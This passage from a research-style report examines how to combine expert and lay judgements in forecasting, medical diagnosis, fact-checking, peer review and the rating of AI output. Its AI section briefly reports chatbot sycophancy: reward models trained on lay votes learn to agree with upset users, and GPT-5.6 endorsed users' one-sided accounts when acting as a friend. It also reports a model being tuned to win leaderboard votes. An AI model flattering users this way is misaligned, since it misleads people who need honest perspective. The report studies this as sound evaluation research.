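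The usual alternative, checking the weights on held-out questions, approved worse weights 20 per cent of the time when each judge had made 32 judgements. Contribution weights were harder to assess. More than half of the comparisons were inconclusive, often because the method had given every judge equal weight, which also makes it a fairly safe choice.

Huang and colleagues also applied the test to professional economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank. For inflation, about 32 past forecasts from each economist were enough to trust the theoretically ideal weights, and contribution weights needed fewer. For unemployment, the ideal weights needed about 48 and contribution weights about 40. The true requirements may be higher, because forecasts for neighbouring quarters tend to have correlated errors, and a random split puts some of them in the data that set the weights and others in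 the data that test them.

Cooke's model often uses only about ten seed questions, which is consistent with these figures. Its calibration scores usually differ by a factor of 10,000 or more between the best and worst experts in a panel, so a few questions can identify the worst. Its gains come mainly from narrower ranges, and an organiser can measure a range's width without knowing any of the answers. Estimating how experts' errors vary together takes much more data.

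### Shrinking the weights

An organiser with some data, but not enough, can shrink her estimated weights towards a safer default. If the default is equal weighting, moving halfway changes the misleading split of 96 to 4 into 73 to 27. This lowers the mean squared error from 98 to 92, close to the 90 that equal weights would give.

Su and colleagues use a different default, in which judges with better records start with more weight. Their method then reduces the weight of anyone whose current forecast is far from the group's. In one version, it chooses the weights wᵢ, which must be non-negative and add up to 1, to minimise

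Σ wᵢ²dᵢ² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here dᵢ is the distance between a judge's forecast and the centre of the group, sᵢ is her default weight, and λ controls how closely the final weights follow the defaults. Suppose three judges forecast 10, 12 and 20. The third has a default weight of 60 per cent because of her excellent record, and the other two have 20 per cent each. With λ at 60, the third judge's weight falls to 45 per cent because her forecast is the furthest from the mean. The combined forecast is 15.1, between the plain mean of 14 and the 16.4 that the default weights would give.

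In tests on forecasts of Walmart's sales and on economists' forecasts, this method was more accurate than rules that used only past performance or only current forecasts. It did consistently well when past performance and current forecasts had similar influence. The sales forecasts came from teams in a forecasting competition, where statistical models were common, so the economists' forecasts are better evidence about human judgement.

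Giving outliers less weight is risky, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, because a judge who disagrees with everyone may know something the others don't, like the lay judge who noticed that the feverish child was seven weeks old. A good track record protects such a judge under this method, but newcomers don't have one. The surprisingly popular method instead looks for signs that a minority is better informed.

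### Letting judges delegate

The organiser could also let the judges set the weights. Under liquid democracy, each voter either votes or passes their vote to someone else, who then casts both. Lay judges who know that they know little could give an expert extra weight by passing on their votes, without any seed questions.

Alessandra Casella and colleagues ran experiments in which voters could delegate their votes to better-informed voters. The voters delegated too much, and their groups made worse decisions than they would have if everyone had voted. Groups also did worse with delegation than when people could abstain.

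The harm comes from losing independent votes. Take a panel of 15 with one expert who is right 80 per cent of the time and 14 lay judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time:

| Lay judges who delegate to the expert | Panel is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 6 | 80% |
| 7 or more | 80% (the expert decides alone) |

Two delegations help because they give the expert about the weight she deserves. With five or more, the panel is less accurate than if nobody had delegated. If the expert were right only 70 per cent of the time, the panel would be right 80 per cent of the time with no delegation and 70 per cent with seven or more.

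Each lay judge has reason to delegate, since the expert is more likely to be right than he is. But he can't see how many others are delegating. An organiser who allows delegation should probably cap how many votes one person can hold.

### Which rule suits which panel

Equal weighting is the right starting point for most new panels, and whether to change the weights depends on what the organiser has learned about her judges.

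| What the organiser has | Best-supported rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only credentials | Equal weighting among people who meet a minimum standard | The whole profession may share a bias |
| Ten or more seed questions, and a need for ranges | Classical model | Narrower ranges that are slightly less well calibrated |
| A reliable ranking of judges who differ greatly in skill | Average of the top few | One or two wrong choices cancel the gain |
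| About 30 to 50 past answers from each judge | Contribution weights, or ideal weights if they pass Huang and colleagues' test | Past questions may not resemble the new one |
| One factual question, no track record, and a minority who probably know the answer | Surprisingly popular answer | Those who know may not realise that others don't |
| Confidence ratings from judges with untested calibration | Equal weighting | Overconfident judges would gain the most from confidence weights |

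## Crowds and professionals in medicine, fact-checking and peer review

Doctors, fact-checkers and peer reviewers make judgements for a living, so studies of their work resemble a panel organiser's situation more closely than studies of people guessing the results of an experiment do. However, it is often harder to tell who was right. Later tests can settle whether a patient had cancer, but for a news article researchers usually have only other professionals' verdicts, and for a grant proposal they may have nothing to check the judgements against.

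| What people judged | What researchers compared it with | How good the yardstick is |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms and images of skin lesions | The patient's known diagnosis | Strong |
| Written teaching cases | The diagnosis that the case's author had in mind | Fairly strong, though the author may be mistaken |
| News articles | The verdicts of several fact-checkers | Moderate, because fact-checkers often disagree |
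| Reviews of scientific papers | Senior reviewers' ratings of each review | Weak, because nobody defined a good review |
| Grant proposals | Other evaluators' scores | No measure of true quality |

The medical crowds consist mostly of doctors and medical students, so they provide good evidence about pooling the judgements of trained people, including those trained in a different specialty, but very weak evidence about lay judges.

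### Pooled diagnosis

On the website of the Human Diagnosis Project, doctors write up cases from their own practice and other users try to solve them. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, analysed 1,572 of these cases and the answers of 2,069 users. About three-fifths of the users were still in specialist training, a fifth were fully qualified and a fifth were medical students. Each user gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which counted as correct if one of the first three matched the diagnosis the case's author intended.

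To combine the lists, Barnett and colleagues gave a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third of a point for each third, and so on. Suppose three doctors consider a patient with chest pain. One lists pneumonia, then a blood clot in the lung, then pleurisy. Another lists a clot and then pneumonia, and the last lists a heart attack and then a clot. The clot comes top with 2 points, even though only one doctor put it first, followed by pneumonia with 1.5, a heart attack with 1 and pleurisy with 0.33.

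| Who made the diagnosis | Cases correct |
|---|---|
| One medical student | 55.8% |
| One fully qualified doctor | 63.9% |
| One user of any kind | 62.5% |
| Two users | 75.0% |
| Five users | 80.3% |
| Nine users | 85.6% |

Some of this gain could come from the scoring, because a doctor who lists only one diagnosis has one chance to be right, while a group's list will usually fill all three places. But when Barnett and colleagues took only one diagnosis from each person and only the top one from the group, groups of nine still beat individuals by about 20 percentage points.

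Groups of doctors from other fields also beat single specialists on cases from the specialists' own fields. The specialists were right on 66.3 per cent of 166 such cases, pairs of non-specialists on 77.7 per cent, and groups of nine on 85.5 per cent. Only the non-specialists had the benefit of averaging, as the lay crowd did in the comparison with the single butcher. Individually, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, and Barnett and colleagues didn't test groups of specialists. An organiser who can find only one specialist should still get at least one other doctor's independent opinion.

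Real patients are harder to diagnose than teaching cases, because whoever writes a teaching case has already chosen which symptoms and test results to include, and probably chose a case with a clear answer. Deciding whether two diagnoses match also takes some judgement. When two of the researchers marked the same trial answers, they agreed with a kappa of 0.70.

General practitioners (GPs) often see patients with vaguer problems. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) took GPs' diagnoses from two earlier studies and combined them in simulated groups. Group diagnoses that weighted every GP equally were substantially more accurate than the average GP's, and the improvement was greater in larger groups. Blanchard and colleagues also tried a rule based on seniority, but years of experience were not reliably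 linked to accuracy, so seniority is a poor basis for weights here.

### Doctors of unequal skill

In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) studied when a group of doctors diagnoses more accurately than its best member. They used 101 radiologists' readings of 182 mammograms and 40 dermatologists' judgements of 108 skin lesions, and combined the doctors' answers either by majority vote or by adopting the most confident doctor's answer. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, a summary of the research, groups beat their best member only if the members were about equally accurate; if their accuracy differed too much, the pooled diagnosis was worse than the best doctor's own.

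If three doctors' errors are independent, a majority vote is more accurate than the best doctor alone only if the other two doctors' log-odds weights add up to more than hers. If she is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two are as accurate as each other, each of them must be right more than 75 per cent of the time. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, that threshold falls to 67 per cent. Correlated errors would raise these thresholds.

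The organiser can use the best doctor only if she knows who that is. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for images of the lower spine, and recommends pooling decisions when individual accuracy is unknown. A hospital that keeps records of confirmed diagnoses could measure each radiologist's accuracy and then group those of similar skill.

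A radiologist who calls back more patients will find more cancers but also alarm more healthy people. In Wolf, Krause and colleagues' *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), combining several radiologists' readings of the same mammogram increased the number of cancers detected and reduced false alarms, compared with single radiologists. The groups were therefore better at distinguishing patients with cancer from healthy ones, which greater caution alone would not achieve.

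Less skilled judges can sometimes match an expert if there are enough of them. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, single non-experts identified the right disease 58.6 per cent of the time, simulated groups of eight non-experts 68.5 per cent, and single experts 68.4 per cent. The images came from a web-based training platform, whose users have probably had more practice than the general public.

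In *The Wisdom of the Confident Crowd in Medical Image Decision-making* (Hasan and Trueblood, 2022), undergraduates and medical professionals looked at each image of a cell twice, each time saying whether it was cancerous and rating their confidence. Keeping the more confident of a person's two answers improved both groups' performance. This is safer than comparing confidence ratings between judges, because someone who is overconfident about everything gains no influence. The method needs only one judge, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes confidently both times.

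### Two tests of lay fact-checking

There are far more posts than professional fact-checkers can check, and many people distrust them. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked whether lay people could help. They used 207 articles from a set that Facebook's software had selected as popular, possibly false or about subjects such as politics and health. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to half an hour. The lay judges were 1,128 American online workers, who each read only the headlines and opening sentences of 20 articles and spent about 36 seconds on each. Half of them also saw the publisher's name. Everyone rated the articles on seven scales related to accuracy, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

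All three fact-checkers chose the same label (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49 per cent of articles, and the correlation between their scores averaged 0.62. When the publisher's name was shown, the scores of eight lay people, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than the fact-checkers' correlation with one another. With 22 lay people, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher.

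That doesn't mean 22 lay people are better than a fact-checker. The figure of 0.62 compares one fact-checker with another, while 0.66 compares the crowd with the average of three, which is easier to match. If the three were all equally similar, a fourth fact-checker of the same kind would have a correlation with their average of

0.62/√((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3) = 0.72

Allen and colleagues also had four professional journalists check the same articles, and the journalists' average had a correlation of 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average. The lay crowd agreed less with the fact-checkers than this small group of professionals did. It still did well for people who spent half a minute on a headline, and ten ratings cost about 90 cents.

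The crowd was also less accurate on the articles that divided the professionals. In the researchers' simulations, a crowd of 26 correctly classified 83 per cent of articles as true or not true when all three fact-checkers had agreed, and 74 per cent when they had disagreed. Some of the classifications counted as correct in the second group may be no more correct than the rest, because the answer depended on which two fact-checkers happened to agree.

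Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got a more discouraging result. They had professionals and lay people evaluate 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication, and collected 12,883 lay evaluations. In *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), members of the team report that a single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8 per cent of the time. Lay crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63 per cent of the time, whether or not the crowds were politically balanced.

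The best two machine-learning programs that combined the lay answers did slightly better than a simple vote. They reached 68 per cent, against 69.4 per cent for a single fact-checker on the same articles. But most of the programs were no better than a simple vote, so the best two results may be partly due to luck.

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Flagged by Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality publishers | Popular stories from low-quality publishers |
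| Age of articles | Often months or years | Up to three days |
| What lay people read | Headline and opening sentence | Whole article |
| Standard for the crowd to reach | One fact-checker's agreement with another | One fact-checker's agreement with the others' most common verdict |

Godel and colleagues point to the differences in the first three rows. In unpublished work, they had found that people are much better at judging articles from mainstream publishers than articles from low-quality ones. The truth of older stories has often been settled publicly, so some of Allen and colleagues' participants may have remembered the answer. Reading the whole article might help lay judges, but it also gives a dishonest writer more space to persuade them. The standards in the last row probably matter too, since the one Godel and colleagues used is harder for a crowd to meet.

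No experiment has varied all these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Godel and colleagues' design is closer to the work social media companies most need help with, because a false story does much of its harm in the first few days. An organiser could reasonably use a lay crowd to decide which articles professionals should check first, but letting the crowd label new stories by itself would be risky.

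### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, lets volunteers write and rate notes that add context to misleading posts. It began testing the system in 2021 as Birdwatch and later renamed it Community Notes. Saeed et al. (2022) compared Birdwatch's volunteers with professional fact-checkers and found that the crowd did about as well in some settings but was inconsistent in others. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system.

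A note doesn't appear under a post just because most raters like it. People who usually disagree must both rate it helpful. X's basic model estimates each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, which the model infers from past ratings. For the note, fₙ measures how much it appeals to one viewpoint over the other, and iₙ is its helpfulness after adjusting for viewpoint. In the published version of the rule, a note generally needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear.

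Suppose raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and would normally give a note 0.2 out of 1. One camp gives note A an average of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.15, while both give note B 0.70. If nine in ten raters come from the first camp, A averages 0.87 and B averages 0.70, so a simple vote would favour A. The model attributes much of A's support to viewpoint. Ignoring a technical adjustment for small samples, A's helpfulness is 0.35 and B's is 0.50, so only B appears.

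The rule gives weight to breadth of support instead of expertise. A virologist's rating of a note about vaccines counts no more than the rating of anyone else with the same rating history. This makes some sense because, as Goldman's formula implies, agreement between people with different biases is better evidence than agreement between people who share a bias. But the rule can't correct a misconception that both camps share, and it will block an accurate note if one camp firmly believes the falsehood it corrects.

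The notes that do appear seem mostly accurate, at least on medical subjects. In *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (2024), researchers checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. Many questions about vaccines have well-established answers, so the figure may be lower for notes about breaking news.

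Coverage is much worse. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, analysed about 1.7 million notes in 2025 and found that more than 90 per cent were never published. Some were presumably wrong or unnecessary, but requiring broad agreement will also leave many good notes unpublished, especially on the most divisive subjects.

Notes also often arrive late. The institute found that the average delay before a note appeared fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that a note cut later reposts by about 46 per cent. Over the whole life of a post, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because most reposting happened before the note appeared.

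Volunteers also rely on professionals' work. Borenstein and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* that notes cited fact-checking organisations up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested. Only about one note in twenty cited one, but the share was higher for notes on posts connected to wider false narratives, which take more research to refute. Counting links probably understates the dependence, since a volunteer may learn from a fact-check and then cite the original document. If companies that adopt notes also stop paying fact-checkers, volunteers will have less research to draw on.

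### Novice reviewers

Scientific conferences have a similar shortage of experts. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, tried to find new reviewers for ICML, a leading conference on machine learning. They advertised to master's and junior PhD students at five American universities, and 134 people each submitted a trial review of an unpublished paper. The papers' authors and other researchers judged the reviews without seeing the reviewers' credentials. The 52 people who wrote the best reviews became ICML reviewers.

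Each novice had a senior researcher to consult, examples of good practice and extra reminders. The mentors noticed that many of the novices' first drafts discussed the authors instead of the paper, and asked the novices to correct this. Mentoring all 52 took about half as much work as one senior reviewer's job.

Senior reviewers, who didn't know which reviewers were novices, rated the reviews from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations). The novices' reviews averaged 2.26, and those of the conference's 3,012 regular reviewers averaged 2.08. The novices also wrote longer reviews and updated 61 per cent of them after the authors replied to criticisms, compared with 43 per cent for the regular reviewers.

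The comparison favoured the novices in several ways. They had three papers each, while regular reviewers had 5.4 on average, and the novices' papers were closer to their interests. People may also try harder the first time they review. Since nobody told the senior reviewers what "quality" meant, they may have rewarded length. Stelmakh and colleagues conclude that such novices can usefully supplement experienced reviewers but not replace them. They suggest that junior reviewers could check details such as proofs while senior ones judge a paper's importance.

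These novices were graduate students in machine learning or related fields, so the experiment is better evidence about credentials than about lay judgement. Only 12 per cent of the chosen reviewers met the conference's usual requirements for volunteers, compared with 13 per cent of all 134 candidates. Previous reviewing experience was equally uninformative, since 37 per cent of the chosen group had some, compared with 36 per cent of all candidates. The usual requirements would have excluded most of the people who wrote the best trial reviews.

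### Specialists and novel proposals

Specialists may judge work in their own field differently from everyone else. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using a real competition for research on diseases of the hormone system. They randomly assigned 150 proposals among 142 researchers at one medical school, only some of whom worked on these diseases. Each researcher scored 15 proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

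Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Random assignment makes it unlikely that specialists had received worse proposals. Ranking the proposals by their closest evaluators' scores, instead of everyone's average, moved them by an average of about 32 places.

Nobody measured the proposals' true quality, so the specialists may have been too harsh or the others too generous. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults. When they statistically removed some of the random variation from the specialists' scores, the specialists' ranking of the best proposals differed more from the wider group's. They take this as a sign that specialists were detecting real differences. This evidence is indirect, because removing random variation would not remove a bias that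 specialists share.

If the closest specialists score one proposal and the most distant evaluators score another of equal quality, the second will score about a point higher, so comparing the two scores directly is misleading. The organiser can avoid this by having the same people score every proposal, or by adjusting for how strict each evaluator is and how close the proposal is to her field.

The direction of this bias may depend on the procedure. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study of the US National Institutes of Health by the economist Danielle Li, which found that applicants who cited members of the evaluating committee were more likely to get grants. The committee members knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals openly. Specialists may judge ideas near their own harshly without knowing who proposed them, but more kindly when they know that the applicant belongs to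 their circle.

Evaluators also marked down very novel proposals. To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues paired up each proposal's standard subject keywords and calculated what share of the pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose with novelty at first, but fell sharply for the most novel fifth of proposals. This finding is less certain than the one about specialists, because nobody can assign novelty at random and the analysis used only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Very novel projects may also fail more often, in which case lower scores would be reasonable.

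If evaluators do undervalue novelty, changing the balance between specialists and outsiders probably won't help. The penalty for novelty didn't differ significantly with an evaluator's distance from the subject, so both groups seem to share it. All the evaluators were accomplished medical researchers, so the study can't show whether lay people would have been more open to new ideas. An organiser who wants to fund some unusual projects could tell evaluators this, show them a measure of each proposal's novelty, or set aside part of the budget for such projects.

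### Selection, training and balance

When a crowd is already large, choosing better lay judges mainly reduces the number needed. Allen and colleagues compared their usual crowd with crowds of people who scored above the median on political knowledge, or on a test of whether they think carefully before answering. With 26 raters, neither kind of selection significantly improved agreement with the fact-checkers. But a selected crowd needed only about half as many people to agree with the fact-checkers as closely as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. In Godel and colleagues' study, a crowd with high political knowledge reached 64 per cent, barely above the other crowds, so selection didn't close the gap with professionals.

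Selection can also import the professionals' biases. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on non-political articles. This may be because Democrats judged these articles more accurately, because the fact-checkers shared some of their assumptions, or both. An organiser who used the fact-checkers' verdicts as seed questions would end up with a mostly Democratic crowd, and couldn't tell from those verdicts whether that crowd was more accurate. Allen and colleagues didn't pay participants for matching the fact-checkers, so that nobody could accuse the crowd of sharing the fact-checkers' bias.

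Political balance did little to raise measured agreement, since a crowd of only Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers at least as well as a balanced one. Balance is useful because opposite biases partly cancel and neither side can dismiss the result as the other's opinion. It works best when the groups being balanced are the ones that matter for the question. Allen and colleagues warn that a majority could otherwise approve falsehoods about a minority group. A crowd with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still include very few members of that group.

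The benefit of training is harder to measure, because Stelmakh and colleagues mentored everyone they selected. The novices might have done as well without mentors, or mentoring might have helped a randomly chosen group do as well. An organiser could test both possibilities by giving all recruits a trial task, mentoring a random half, and comparing mentored and unmentored recruits who did equally well on the trial.

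## Expert and lay raters of AI output

Peer reviewers and fact-checkers mostly judge other people's finished work. People who rate AI output also help shape later output, because developers train new versions of a system on their ratings.

### How ratings enter AI development

Some raters label chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, and developers train a filter on the labels. Others see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Raters also grade replies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing systems. AI judges now do much of this grading, but researchers usually check them against human raters, so the choice of human raters still matters.

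A reward model usually gives each reply a score, r, and assumes that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability

1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose reply A warmly agrees with everything an upset user says, while reply B gently questions the user's account, and that 80 per cent of lay raters but only 20 per cent of therapists prefer A. If a share s of the comparisons favour A, the model learns a gap of ln(s/(1 − s)) between the scores of A and B.

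| Comparisons by lay raters | Comparisons by therapists | Share preferring A | A's lead in the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 80% | +1.39 |
| 900 | 100 | 74% | +1.05 |
| 500 | 500 | 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 20% | −1.39 |

Each group's weight is the share of comparisons it supplies. A developer who collects nine lay comparisons for every one from a therapist, perhaps because lay comparisons are cheaper, will train the chatbot to agree with people, though she may never have decided to give lay opinion so much weight. She could weight the two groups equally by counting each comparison from a therapist nine times.

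Jafari and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. A developer can afford to hire experts for a set that small, but the habits of two or three people may affect every reply the model gives.

### Cheap labels for simple tasks

The best-known early case for lay raters is *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?* (2008), by Rion Snow and colleagues. They paid online workers to do five language tasks, such as rating how much joy or fear a news headline expressed. On the emotion task, the average of about four workers' ratings was as good as one expert's. Snow and colleagues also improved the combined labels by giving more weight to workers who did well on items with known answers, an early use of seed questions.

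Anyone who reads English fluently can tell whether a headline is frightening, so the workers' errors were probably mostly random. Much of what raters judge today is harder, because a chatbot's wrong answers can be as well written as its right ones, and lay raters may all miss the same omission.

AI judges are a new alternative to lay raters and can label thousands of replies for very little money. An organiser who once chose between one expert and four online workers can now have an expert check a sample of an AI judge's labels.

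### What trained raters notice

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compared three experts with crowdworkers and AI judges. The raters read 200 text conversations from four datasets, in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. People wrote the supportive messages, so the study is indirect evidence about rating chatbots, but rating chatbots takes much the same skill.

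Across 21 rating questions, the median kappa between two experts was 0.58. Kappa with the experts' median rating was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.60 for an AI judge. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with each other, even though a median is easier to match than one expert's ratings.

The crowdworkers also erred mostly by scoring too high. Their average scores were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions, and averaging several crowdworkers didn't close the gap. In one conversation, a supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different, which the experts marked as dismissing the other person's feelings. One crowdworker agreed, but three others thought the reply validated those feelings, encouraged the person to say more, or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give people credit for meaning well.

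The 2026 study *What Users Cannot See* looks for a subtler fault in chatbots: endorsing an upset person's version of events rather than just comforting them, for instance by agreeing that a friend who cancelled dinner is selfish. GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts with no special instructions, as a friend, and as a therapist. As a friend, it endorsed people's accounts more often and offered other perspectives less often, while as a therapist it did the opposite.

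In a sample of these replies, 94 American adults rated the friend's and the therapist's almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also looked for endorsement and, by majority vote, identified 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. Where both trained raters saw no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86 per cent of the time.

If the trained raters were right, a flag from a lay majority multiplies the odds that a reply contains endorsement by 0.60/0.14, or about 4.3. The absence of a flag divides those odds by 0.86/0.40, or about 2.2. An organiser could therefore send flagged replies to a trained rater, but she shouldn't rely much on the absence of a flag to rule out endorsement. These figures are rough because there were only 30 instances, and the true detection rate could plausibly be from 42 to 75 per cent.

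The trained raters often disagreed about endorsement, and nobody measured whether endorsement harmed anyone. It may sometimes be the right response, because some people who complain of unfair treatment have been treated unfairly.

### When professionals and the public agree

Expert and lay raters sometimes reach the same verdict. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from an online forum and paired a licensed therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters didn't know during the scoring that some answers came from AI. Both the 150 members of the public and the 23 therapists scored the AI answers higher for clarity, support, respect and overall liking. The therapists also found the AI answers more professionally acceptable.

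Giving therapists more weight would therefore not have changed the result, but the result doesn't show that the AI answers would help people more. The therapists' answers came from a public forum, where quality varies, and the researchers had checked that none of the answers was harmful, which removed the cases in which a therapist's training would matter most. Despite the AI's high scores, about three-quarters of the public said they would rather get help from a human therapist, and 70 per cent of the therapists were "extremely unlikely" to recommend a chatbot for the sort of advice given in a therapy session.

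Wang and colleagues' results may differ from those of *What Users Cannot See* partly because the raters were asked different kinds of question. Wang and colleagues asked therapists for broad impressions, such as whether an answer was supportive and whether they liked it, while the trained raters in *What Users Cannot See* looked for particular behaviours. An organiser who asks experts which answer they like may get little more than additional lay votes.

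### Public votes

Public leaderboards collect lay preferences on a much larger scale. On Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a user types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models by fitting the same kind of formula that reward models use.

In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues had two experts judge a sample of these contests, looking up facts where needed. The public's votes matched an expert's 72 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 79 to 90 per cent between the two experts. This is good agreement for people who vote after a quick read, but the sample pitted GPT-4 Turbo against weaker models, so many of the contests may have been easy to judge.

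Agreement tends to be lower when systems are closer in quality, as Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They hired five experts, mostly computer scientists, to rank research reports by six AI systems, some of which were about equally good. Two experts judged each set of reports and agreed on only 55 per cent of the pairs. Much of the disagreement was between a tie and a preference, and agreement rises to 83 per cent when ties are treated more leniently. Other benchmarks with three or four systems report expert agreement of 68 to 84 per cent. The Chatbot Arena figures are therefore weak evidence about how well public votes separate today's leading models.

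Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta took second place on the leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public later ranked far lower. This shows that a high rank can depend on conversational style, though it doesn't show that experts would have disagreed with the voters.

Even careful overall preferences are little help in identifying what is wrong with a particular reply. In a study by Hwang and colleagues, experts took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports, but their preferences were still a poor guide to whether a report had covered the necessary points or stayed on the subject. Some experts cared most about relevance and others about citations. Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences to rank systems, and separate questions to assess how well a system does on any one quality.

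### Inside and just outside the rater's field

The same experts also judged reports in two tests, the second closer to their own work. In the first, four computer scientists each chose five benchmark questions within or near their field. In the second, all five experts wrote five questions about topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research. An AI judge's overall scores matched the experts' preferences on 65 per cent of pairs in the first test and 57 per cent in the second. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge resembles a researcher from a neighbouring area more than a true specialist.

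They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The tests had 60 and 75 pairs, so the 8-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points and could easily be due to chance. The tests also used different questions, and the researchers had to replace one of the AI systems between them. When the experts marked irrelevant passages, the AI judge instead agreed with specialists more often than with near-specialists.

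In a more suggestive follow-up, the experts reconsidered passages on which they and the AI judge had disagreed about relevance, this time after seeing the judge's reasons. They kept their own answer about equally often in both tests. When they didn't, near-specialists tended to adopt the judge's answer, while specialists more often called it a defensible alternative. Someone who knows a topic well may be better at recognising which questions about it are open. A panel that records only "agree" or "disagree" would lose the information about which questions those are.

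### Experts who disagree with one another

The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed poorly about mental-health replies, even though they had practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes. Across all the ratings, psychiatrist A scored a reply higher than psychiatrist C 52 per cent of the time and lower only 15 per cent of the time. If the two had differed only by chance, these percentages would have been about equal.

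The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5, while C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. In interviews, C explained that to score high, the chatbot had to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

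Jafari and colleagues say that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in their breakdown it was slightly greater on replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The psychiatrists' scores deviated from their average by 0.602 points on those replies, 0.598 on suicide, 0.566 on self-harm and 0.461 on attention deficit disorder. The psychiatrists disagreed more on dangerous subjects, though the highest and lowest figures differ by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

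Experts can also disagree about questions that involve hardly any values. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) tested a search tool that their company sells. Three experts with biomedical PhDs read AI answers and marked whether each one stated a particular claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. The task is close to reading comprehension, yet the experts' alpha was only 0.49. Dorm and Vesterbacka had decided beforehand that they would need an alpha of at least 0.667 to call an AI judge adequate, so they withheld a verdict on the two AI judges they tested.

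Agreement ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure is based on only 16 claims. Each expert labelled answers from all four medical fields in the test, probably including some outside her own. Biomedical PhDs span many specialties, and a sepsis specialist may know little more than a lay reader about some points of immunology.

### Why averaging can't settle a difference in standards

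Psychiatrist C's scores were low because C applied a stricter rule to every reply, so averaging couldn't cancel the difference as it could random errors. Averaging C's scores with A's gives about 3 out of 5, which neither rule would produce.

The result depends on how many raters use each standard. Suppose a hundred psychiatrists rate the same replies, and each uses either A's standard or C's. If 75 use A's, the average will be about 3.4, and if only 25 do, it will be about 2.5. A developer who requires an average of at least 3 will release the chatbot in the first case and hold it back in the second. Hiring more raters would make either average more precise, but the developer still wouldn't know which mixture of raters was right.

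Reliability statistics can conceal the problem. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Across all the psychiatrists' ratings, the reliability of a single rating (r) was 0.27, and that of an average of three was 0.53. An average of ten would reach 0.79, which common guidelines call excellent. But that reliability would mean only that another ten psychiatrists from the same population would give a similar average. If that population were split between two schools of thought, the average would reliably reflect the share of psychiatrists in each.

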